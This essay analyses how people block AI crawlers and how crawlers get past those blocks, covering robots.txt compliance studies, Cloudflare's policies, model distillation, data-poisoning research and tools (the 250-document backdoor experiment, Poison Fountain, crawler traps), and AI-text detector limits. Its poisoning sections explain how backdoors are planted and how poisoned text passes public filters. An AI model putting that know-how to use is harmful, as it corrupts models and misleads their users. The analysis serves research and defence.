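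Crawlers can fake their identity more easily than their behaviour. Hoetzlein (2025), in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LOGRIP*, studied the records of a water-testing organisation in Ithaca, New York, which received over 150,000 page requests in 20 days. He estimates that 80–95% came from AI crawlers and other bots, most of which stayed within ordinary rate limits. His program flags IP addresses that are active for more hours a day than a person would be, or for many days in a row, and then applies the same tests to groups of neighbouring addresses. It would have cut traffic in these records by 94%. Hoetzlein had no independent record of which visitors were people, so this figure does not show how many people the program would have blocked.

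By default, the program blocks any address that makes more than 100 requests a day. A crawler would therefore need at least 334 addresses, preferably on unrelated networks, to copy a million-page site in 30 days. But it could use the same addresses on thousands of other sites at the same time, and no single site owner would see the whole pattern.

A signature helps a website recognise a crawler. The crawler's operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The crawler signs each request with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. This shows who sent the request, but not what the sender will do with the page. An operator that wants to hide its crawler can leave out the signature and label the requests as coming from Chrome, so signatures keep out such crawlers only if the site can also spot unsigned bots by other means.

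### Who obeys robots.txt

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the internet standard for robots.txt, under which the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Several publishers have told Digiday that the file is "unfit for purpose". Two studies from 2025 measured how well it works.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues made the robots.txt file on a busy website at their university stricter every two weeks. Bots waited the requested 30 seconds between pages 62% of the time on average. Only 31% of requests complied when the file limited most bots to one folder, and 26% when it banned them altogether. Liu and colleagues set up two websites that banned AI crawlers and recorded visits for six months. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that came on their own obeyed the ban.

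| Crawler | Kept to one folder (Kim and colleagues) | Obeyed a full ban (Kim and colleagues) | Obeyed a full ban (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Amazonbot (Amazon, AI search) | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user requests) | 13% | 100% | Yes when tested, apart from one unexplained visit |
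| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | 90% | 20% | Did not visit |
| Applebot (Apple, AI search) | 44% | 4% | Yes |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 0% | 3% | No |

The two studies disagree most about Applebot, and Apple's documentation offers a likely explanation. Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a robots.txt file has rules for Googlebot but doesn't mention Applebot. Kim and colleagues had exempted Googlebot from their bans at the university's request, so Applebot may have been obeying the file as Apple interprets it. Impostors can also make a crawler seem less compliant than it is, because any bot can use its name. Some crawlers may have relied on an old copy of the file, since 15 of the 47 bots in the two strictest tests never fetched it.

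The larger companies' crawlers mostly obeyed a full ban in robots.txt, but smaller operators' crawlers often did not. Liu and colleagues also tested 23 outside services that fetch pages for apps built on ChatGPT. Only one fetched robots.txt and obeyed it properly, and 20 never fetched it. A large developer has a reputation to protect and is worth suing, which may affect its behaviour more than its ability to evade a block does. However, these tests cover only crawlers that give a recognisable name, and a developer can buy data from somebody who ignored robots.txt.

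Many people who would like to use robots.txt do not know about it or cannot edit it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. Only one of eight hosting services popular with artists let users edit the file directly. Squarespace offers a single button to keep AI crawlers out. Only 17% of the 293 artists' sites it hosted had turned it on, although 75% of the surveyed artists wanted to ban such crawlers.

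### The cost of giving a name

Site owners who refuse crawlers outright usually start by checking the name a crawler declares. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often sites refuse crawlers this way. The paper uses "cloaking" to mean showing different pages to different visitors, which is unrelated to the cloaks that artists put on images.

Chen and colleagues started with the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026. They removed domains that had no ordinary page, refused even Chrome or belonged to the same site as another, which left 4,705 sites. Their program requested each page as Chrome, then under 15 other identities in random order with another Chrome request mixed in, then as Chrome again. The connection and software stayed the same, so in nearly every case only the name differed. They counted a refusal only if all the Chrome requests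 succeeded, and they ignored differences in content no larger than the normal variation between two visits.

| Name the program sent | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra request) | 0.2% |
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unfamiliar research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User (Anthropic, user requests) | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user requests) | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 26.2% |
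| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 27.8% |

When Chen and colleagues repeated the refused requests four to five days later, sites again refused 98.6% of those made under AI names. Another 5% of sites sent ChatGPT-User an altered page, but 3% did the same to the unfamiliar bot, so most alterations were probably not aimed at AI. One clear exception was a major news publisher that sent AI visitors a bank's sponsored text, which people using browsers never saw.

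Robots.txt often did not match how sites treated ChatGPT-User and similar tools. Sites whose robots.txt did not ban these tools accounted for 88% of the refusals, while 62% of sites that did ban such a tool still sent it the page.

Sites may mostly be refusing impostors. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses network addresses that the company publishes, to open 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation Claude-User. It retrieved 77% of them and skipped 14% because of robots.txt or other opt-outs. Sites blocked only 2%. Sites treated the fake Googlebot similarly, which fits this explanation. But the test covered only Anthropic's fetcher, and the results for OpenAI's might differ.

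When the program called itself Chrome instead of using an AI name, 61% of its refusals disappeared. Blocking by name therefore mainly affects crawlers that name themselves and cannot prove who they are, while a dishonest crawler can avoid it by changing one line of text. Chen and colleagues conclude that honesty carries little penalty for companies with published addresses but a large one for open-source agents and researchers. That penalty appears smaller for small operators who use a name of their own, since only 5.7% of sites in the study refused the unfamiliar bot. It also depends heavily on who handles a site's traffic. Among sites that use Akamai, a large company that delivers web pages for others, 32% refused the unfamiliar bot, compared with only 0.9% of Cloudflare's customers, although 27% of Cloudflare's customers refused ChatGPT-User.

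### Small sites behind a large firm

Cloudflare and Akamai sit between visitors and websites. Their servers receive a request first and either answer it, pass it on or refuse it. Together, the two companies handled 49% of the sites in the study and 75% of the refusals.

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, according to Lee and Becker's July 2026 announcement for the company, *Your site, your rules*. That scale gives small sites the same kind of pooled information that Gmail has about spam. If a crawler takes three pages a day from each of 100,000 sites, no owner will notice anything odd, but a company that handles all those sites can see 300,000 daily requests. Cloudflare also offers its AI controls to non-paying customers, so a hobbyist can use much the same barrier as a publisher.

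Few website owners used Cloudflare's option to block AI bots when they had to turn it on themselves. In late 2024, Liu and colleagues found it turned on at only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites they could check. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers unless the owner allowed them (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, *Towards an Agent-First Web*, 2026). It argued that search engines had always sent visitors in exchange for copying pages. Bandara and colleagues cite its estimate that, by mid-2025, Anthropic's crawler took 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back.

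By December 2025, Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion AI scraping requests in five months, or about 2.7 billion a day, according to Slashdot's *Cloudflare Says It Blocked 416 Billion AI Scraping Requests In 5 Months* (2025). The count comes from Cloudflare, which sells blocking, and it probably includes repeated attempts at the same pages, so it is a poor measure of how many pages developers failed to get.

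Cloudflare also lets website owners charge crawlers for each page. Its servers answer a crawler's request with a price and a demand for payment. Such demands made up 3.9% of the refusals that Chen and colleagues recorded for requests made under AI crawlers' names. At a tenth of a cent each, the 416 billion requests would have cost $416 million. Unlike a CAPTCHA, the charge doesn't inconvenience legitimate visitors, as long as Cloudflare can tell them from crawlers. Developers could easily avoid it if they could pass their crawlers off as people.

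Lee and Becker rely partly on reputation to deter developers from disguising their crawlers. Cloudflare gives a crawler "Verified" status if its operator is honest about its identity and does not abuse its access, and removes the status if the operator breaks the rules. A developer caught disguising its crawler could therefore lose access to a large part of the web at once. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using crawlers disguised as Chrome on sites that had blocked its declared crawlers, and removed its verification. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Lee and Becker concede that this system may leave out people who cannot afford to be identifiable.

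### Why Googlebot got through

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for search and for its AI products, so a site that blocks it disappears from Google's results. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, overstated the problem in a complaint reported by Slashdot: "You can't opt out of one without opting out of both". As Liu and colleagues explain, an owner can tell Google not to train its models on a site's pages by using robots.txt to ban Google-Extended, a name that no actual crawler uses. But this did not keep pages out of the AI summaries in Google's search results. Cloudflare argued that publishers had no choice but to accept these summaries, although they sent back very few visitors.

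In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced a plan to force the issue. From September 15, Cloudflare would judge a crawler with several purposes by the strictest rule that applied to any of them. A site that blocked AI training would then also block Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot, unless its owner chose otherwise. In August, Cloudflare's *Say it once* listed four conditions under which such a crawler could avoid the block:

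1. It must respect a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
2. Its operator must let sites opt out of AI summaries.
3. The operator must show owners which of their pages it made available for training, and how they performed in search.
4. The operator must show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

Cloudflare then dropped the planned block, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026). Its customers can now refuse training while letting Googlebot in for search, and Cloudflare adds the refusal to robots.txt for them. Google and Apple honour such refusals, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026), and Rijo reports that Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes this arrangement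 as a model shared with Google, Apple and Microsoft.

Googlebot still gets through, and a site's refusal to let Google train on its content is still a request that Google chooses to honour. But that refusal now applies to the 17% of Cloudflare's sites that block AI training, without each owner having to learn about Google-Extended. Fewer than 1% of Cloudflare's sites refuse search crawlers, which helps explain why the planned block was risky. The sites depended on the visitors Google sent, so Google did not need to disguise its crawler or outspend anyone. Cloudflare could bargain with Google in a way that an individual site hardly could, because it spoke for millions of sites, but their owners had to accept the terms it settled for.

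### Law as a barrier

Getting past a barrier can cost little at first but much more if the owner later sues. American courts have given little help to owners who left pages open to everyone. In 2022 a federal appeals court held, in a case between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, that copying public pages probably did not break the main federal anti-hacking law. But hiQ lost on LinkedIn's claim that it had broken the site's user agreement, and later that year it accepted a $500,000 judgment. In 2024 another federal judge dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data seller Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control public posts whose copyright belonged to its users.

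The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers stronger protection. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work, and allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each page as a separate violation, copying a million pages would cost at least $200 million, far more than any of the tolls above.

Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and PCMag, argued that OpenAI had broken this law by ignoring robots.txt. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, rejected the argument in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. Under this reasoning, a technical barrier may be worth having even if a skilled engineer can get past it, because a court may treat it as an access control, unlike robots.txt.

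Two suits from late 2025 test that idea. In October, Reddit sued Perplexity, the search-data company SerpApi and two others, alleging that they had taken its users' posts from Google's results by getting past Google's system for keeping bots out. Reddit had planted a test post that only Google's search engine could reach, and said that its contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. In December, Google, which runs the world's best-known crawler, also sued SerpApi, alleging that it had bypassed the same system. In these cases the law is mostly a resource for large companies against smaller ones accused of bypassing access controls.

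Robots.txt has more legal weight in Europe. European Union law allows commercial text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable way. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 promise that their crawlers will follow robots.txt. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused.

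But lawsuits are expensive. The New York Times spent $10.8 million on its generative-AI litigation in 2024. A publisher of that size can afford this in the hope of a settlement or licence, but a blogger can't, even with a strong case.

### Licences

A lawsuit or a block can also help a publisher negotiate better terms, as in Skaperdas's model of bargaining. In 2024 News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its articles to OpenAI in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year, and Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Liu and colleagues found that some popular sites had removed their restrictions on AI crawlers, probably because they had signed such agreements.

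It is unclear how much technical blocking contributed to these deals. News Corp and Reddit signed theirs more than a year before Cloudflare's default block, so it cannot have caused them. Both had lawyers and large, hard-to-replace archives. Roger Lynch, head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, called Cloudflare's approach "a game-changer for publishers" in Cloudflare's 2025 press release, but Condé Nast already had a licence with OpenAI.

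Smaller sites have less to bargain with, because a developer can usually find another recipe or travel blog. *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Cloudflare planned to pay publishers when their content shaped an AI answer. Such an arrangement could spread the cost of negotiating across many sites, but it can't make any one site harder to replace.

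### When rivals copy a developer's answers

AI developers are in the same position as website owners when rivals copy from them. A company can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. In 2023, Stanford researchers trained a model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples that cost less than $500 to generate with an OpenAI model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

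In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting answers from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. According to Anthropic, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of these exchanges and redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records.

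Anthropic had advantages that most websites lack, since its users need accounts, it can read what each of them asks, and it charges for use. But if the 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, they would have cost only $240,000 in total. A rival laboratory probably values an answer more than ordinary customers do, so a price high enough to deter the laboratory would drive those customers away first.

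Developers therefore have to rely on identity and behaviour, as websites do. Anthropic said it had built classifiers to spot extraction, tightened its checks on new accounts and shared technical signs of the campaigns with other laboratories and cloud providers. OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. This leaves rivals with less useful material to copy.

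Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had used services that resell access through networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction requests with those of ordinary customers. If several laboratories depend on a few resellers, those resellers could be a bottleneck, as banks were for spammers. But a reseller can replace a closed account much faster than a spammer could replace a bank.

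## Attacks whose cost does not grow with the target: data poisoning

A website owner who can't keep a crawler out can still decide what to send it. Some owners now send pages full of deliberate errors, hoping that a developer will train on them. This is a form of data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Here the developer is the blocker and the resister is the bypasser. The developer usually has far more money, but a huge training set may not protect its model, because some kinds of poisoning need the same number of planted documents regardless of the training set's size.

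### A fixed dose and a fixed share

In a fixed-dose attack, the attacker must plant a set number of documents, n, regardless of the size of the training set. In a fixed-share attack, she must plant a fraction ε of the set's D documents, so her work grows with D. If posting a document costs c and each one has a probability p of reaching the training set, the fixed-dose attack costs cn/p and the fixed-share attack costs cεD/p.

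The table compares a dose of 250 documents with a share of 0.1%, assuming that a planted document averages 1,680 tokens.

| Size of the training set | Documents for a fixed dose | Documents for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 250 | 8.9 million |

Earlier research on poisoning a model's main training data assumed that attackers control a share of it, which implied that the largest models were the safest.

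### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase.

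The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no better protected, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

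Two smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the fine-tuning of a finished model so that it would answer harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These attacks all create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after the trigger. The models behaved normally without the trigger, so Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model they tested was also far smaller than today's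 leading ones, so the number of poisoned documents needed to attack those can only be extrapolated.

### Making a model worse at everything

General quality seems to depend on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text and found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

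Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Since ε is the number of planted documents divided by D, an attacker who faces a training set ten times as large needs ten times as many documents to do the same damage.

Suppose that corrupting 1% of the data raises perplexity by 2% (an invented figure) and that a = 1. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 250 corrupted documents would then raise perplexity by about 0.0003%. If a were 0.5, the increase would still be only 0.025%. Halder and colleagues found that both constants changed with the model's size and the length of training, and their mathematical explanation relies on a much simpler model than a real language model.

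Other experiments with corrupted data support the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) added varying amounts of noise to training data and found that models performed well despite moderate corruption.

Altering a given share of the training data is easier in fine-tuning, where the dataset may be small and come from one owner. *Train in Vain* (2026) describes a way to alter a collection of code so that the programs still work but a model learns less from them. Models fine-tuned on the collection became clearly worse when 10% of it was altered, and one model, StarCoder, lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning at 1%. A company can alter all of its own code to protect it, but that code would be a tiny part of a general training set.

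### What resisters run

Poison Fountain, which became publicly known in January 2026, is the best-known service of this kind for text and code. It generates faulty material on request, and website owners can set their servers to pass it to crawlers. According to Futurism, the project's members regard machine intelligence systems as a threat to humanity and say they "want to inflict damage" on them. Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved, some of them employees of major American AI companies.

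One group writes the generator and any site can use it, so sites don't each have to develop and improve their own. Its developer announced 11 new versions on Reddit between February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site without any work by the owners. The developer also wrote more than half of the posts in the project's Reddit community, so the project depends heavily on one person.

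Crawler traps are designed to waste a crawler's time instead. Nepenthes and Iocaine, which both appeared in January 2025, generate an endless maze of linked pages. Nepenthes sends its pages slowly and fills them with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word according to the words just before it. Zhang and colleagues, in the study of anti-AI communities on Reddit, ran their own crawler on Iocaine and on an ordinary site with similar pages. The crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. On Iocaine, it still had 5,053 addresses waiting when it reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests. Developers can limit this waste in the same way, by having their crawlers stop after a certain number of pages per site.

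Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, a free option for its customers, also sends unwanted crawlers into a maze. The decoy pages contain accurate scientific facts unrelated to the site, according to *Scraping the Web?*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Links to these pages are invisible to people, so a visitor that follows several is probably a bot. Cloudflare uses these visits to improve bot detection for all its customers, so the maze is useful even if every developer caps its crawlers.

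### From a website to a training set

More people pay attention to poisoning than take part in it. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. They used a keyword search and a language model to identify 3,312 posts about specific actions against AI, of which only 151 (4.6%) concerned poisoning. They classified Nightshade as a cloaking tool rather than a poisoning tool. Some of the 151 posts only discuss a tool, so 151 is not the number of poisoning cases. The search also missed most actions that involved no named tool.

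The researchers then followed the tools' output towards a training set. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Three people checked a sample of 322 by hand and found false facts, misused software functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the text. One news report mentioned a baseball team that does not exist, the Fort Worth Astros.

The public filters that the StarCoder2 project used to prepare its training data kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. Of the audited code that got through, 65.2% was defective. The filters check whether a file looks like normal code, and Poison Fountain's files do. However, StarCoder2 takes its data from public code repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% applies only if somebody uploads the code to one. A tool exists that does this, but Reddit posts mentioned it only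 twice.

For text, the results depended on which set of public filters the researchers used:

| Material | Kept by FineWeb's filters | Kept by C4's filters | Kept by DCLM's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

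The filters were not detecting errors here either. Most of the Poison Fountain text they removed failed a rule about the proportion of ordinary words, which real technical documentation failed even more often. Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt a trap page that a blogger had designed. FineWeb's filters kept 16.4% of the pages in one format and 91.9% after a trivial formatting change, while DCLM's filters rejected every page in both formats. Trap makers could therefore get much more text past some filters with almost no effort, but developers could switch to stricter filters.

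Some of this material has already reached Common Crawl, the public web archive. Zhang and colleagues checked eight public sites that Reddit users had said were running such tools. In the archive's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents from three of the sites, all run by the toolmakers. Nepenthes accounted for 495, the blogger's trap for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. The one independent Poison Fountain site on the list did not appear in the archive, so there is little evidence yet that the volunteers' sites contribute anything.

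FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, contains at least one Nepenthes page. Researchers found it by searching two of its monthly crawls, which together hold more than 443 million documents.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text that an outsider adds to other people's web pages, for instance in public comments, would reach a training set. In the paper's sample, 3.4% of pages had comments. Software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the comments inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed a public set of filters. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts. An attack that needs only a fixed number of documents can therefore still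 require a lot of work, and website owners can add to that work by requiring people to log in before they comment.

A false web page can affect a chatbot much faster without entering any training set. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim. Despite the title, the chatbots probably found the page through live search, since developers don't usually retrain their models overnight. Removing the page from search results would end the effect, whereas material in a training set can stay in the model.

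### From a training set to a damaged model

Poison Fountain's supporters see the October 2025 result as confirmation that models are easy to subvert, according to Red Hot Cyber. But getting from 250 documents to a damaged commercial model requires several further assumptions:

1. The planted documents teach the model much the same thing.
2. Enough of them get past the developer's own filters.
3. Their effect lasts through later training.
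4. The developer cannot easily use other data.

The documents in the October 2025 experiment all taught the same response to the same phrase. Poison Fountain's errors share no trigger or wrong answer, so they are closer to general corruption, where the poisoned share of the training data matters. The Nepenthes page in FineWeb was one document among 443 million. Making up even 1% of those crawls would take more than 4 million pages. Even if the 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl had all taught the same thing, they would fall far short of 250.

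Poisoning a model with consistent falsehoods about a narrow subject may take a much smaller share of the training data. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors but scored as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests. Such errors can harm patients, but they would barely reduce the model's usefulness to a company that sells coding software.

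Nobody outside the large developers knows how well their private filters work. TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that these companies clean and review data long before training on it, but cleaning for quality may not catch errors. The public filters missed them, and a language model may not do much better. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers, and the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from poor to moderate. Money would help with this checking. At an assumed five cents per million tokens, having a model read 15 trillion tokens would cost $750,000, which a large developer could afford and most universities could not.

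Developers have cheaper options that do not require judging the content. All three sites in Common Crawl had been named on Reddit, so a developer could exclude them. Graf and colleagues suggest treating pages with open comment forms more cautiously and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. Website owners who pass crawlers to Poison Fountain only because they want to be left alone may even welcome exclusion. It would be a defeat for the people who run Poison Fountain, because they want to damage the models.

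The evidence on whether later training removes the effects of poisoning is mixed. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one brand over another. When this text made up 0.1% of the tokens, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After ordinary training as an assistant, these figures fell to 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

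*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a purpose-built trigger could survive later training, and that larger models were more vulnerable. Poisoned text again made up 0.1% of the data. With the most effective type of trigger, a 4-billion-parameter model misbehaved at least once in 32 tries on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest model. A different type of trigger worked on only about 10% of prompts in the larger model. In a single series of runs with that weaker trigger, reducing the poisoned share to 0.01% or below cut the success rate from 20% to about 1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

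The two studies may have reached different results because they planted different kinds of behaviour. Later training includes many ordinary questions, which could weaken a general preference but may never affect a response to a rare trigger. Neither study tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues' results also show that a small dose of poisoned data can leave a trace without producing a reliable attack, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour.

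Developers can also use data that predates the poisoning tools. FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025, and Zhang and colleagues date Poison Fountain's release to December of that year, so an unchanged copy of FineWeb cannot contain any of its output. Old data lacks recent news and new programming tools, but a developer can buy some of that from publishers. It can also store suspicious pages and filter them again when it has better software. As with cloaked pictures, the resister has to commit to an attack before the developer chooses a defense, and Souly and colleagues make the same point about poisoned text.

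Releasing a model commits the developer too, because if somebody later discovers a backdoor, the developer may have to retrain at great expense. General damage to a model is much easier to catch and undo, because the developer tests its models during training and can go back to an earlier version if quality drops. Causing such damage also tends to take far more material than an attack that leaves the model useful.

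### Harm to other people

Poisoned data can reach people who have nothing to do with the dispute. Common Crawl and FineWeb are public, and universities and small companies train models on them, often using the same public filters that Zhang and colleagues tested. Graf and colleagues add that projects that publish their data sources and filters give attackers more information. Secretive developers with their own filters, the ones most resisters object to, are therefore better protected than open academic projects.

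Speakers of less common languages may also be at greater risk. If a language has only 1 billion tokens of text on the web, about 600 documents make up 0.1% of it, compared with 155,000 for a training set of 260 billion tokens. The richest developers may be able to replace poor-quality web text in such a language by paying people to write more, while a local university may have only the web text to train on.

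Some of the harm also falls on users who did not choose the training data, such as a patient who receives wrong medical advice. Decoys like those in AI Labyrinth largely avoid this problem because their content is accurate. They waste a crawler's resources and help to identify it, but a model trained on them learns only some irrelevant science.

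## The cost of false alarms: detectors of AI-made text and images

Like poisoned data, a detector that mistakes a person's work for a machine's can harm people who have no part in the dispute over AI. The blockers here are the schools, publishers and online platforms that use detectors to find AI-made text and images, and the bypassers are people who pass off AI output as their own. A school can tolerate few false alarms because it may have to defend an accusation at a hearing, and money can reduce this disadvantage but not remove it.

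### One accusation in six

Suppose 5% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 95% of those and flags 1% of the others. It flags 475 of the 500 AI essays and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so one in six flagged essays is human-written. That share depends on how common AI essays are, which a teacher rarely knows. A score of "98% AI-generated" may not be the probability that AI wrote the essay. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that it could be a similarity measure or the share of sentences that look AI-written.

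Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If the false alarm rate is 1% per essay and errors are independent, a student who hands in 40 essays has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

How many false alarms a blocker can accept depends on what it does with a flag. Let K be how many times worse a false alarm is than a miss. As before, π is the share of unwanted texts, h the share of them that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if

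πh > K(1 − π)f.

With π = 5% and h = 95%, f must be below 5%/K. The values of K below are invented.

| Who acts on the flag | K | Highest acceptable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A university that expels students | 100 | 0.05% |
| A teacher who marks the essay down | 10 | 0.5% |
| A developer removing AI text from its training data | 0.1 | 50% |

The detector with a 1% false-alarm rate is therefore unusable for the university and the teacher and far better than the developer needs.

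### A ceiling on every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on how good any detector can be. It measures quality by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The limit depends on the total variation distance, TV, between AI and human writing. Take any collection of texts, and compare the chance that an AI text belongs to it with the chance that a human text does. TV is the largest such difference for any collection. It is 0 if AI writes exactly as people do, and 1 if no text could come from both. The argument has four steps:

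1. At any threshold, the detector flags some collection of texts.
2. By the definition of TV, the share of AI texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV, so h ≤ f + TV.
3. h also cannot exceed 1.
4. AUROC equals the area under the curve of h against f. The highest curve that these two limits allow has an area of

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch with 1% false alarms |
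|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The formula does not depend on the detector, so spending more on the detector can only bring it closer to the limit, not raise the limit.

Sadasivan and colleagues also expect TV to shrink as models improve, but this part of their case is weaker. They estimated that larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, were closer to human web text than smaller ones, but they could only make the estimate by sorting the vocabulary into five groups. Today's chatbots have also had further training as assistants, which gives them a recognisable style. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which commercial detectors classified text from base models, which lack that training, as human. Detectors may therefore be picking up the habits of chatbots, which developers could change.

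### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single sample. As the number of independent samples from the same source grows, the total variation distance between the human set and the AI set approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so if AI writing gets twice as close to human writing, the detector needs about four times as many.

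Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. One sentence is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it. But a detector that flags every 100-sentence text in which at least 52 sentences contain the phrase catches about 96% of AI texts and flags about 1% of human ones. Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two passages instead of one. Rewording the AI text lowered detection by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

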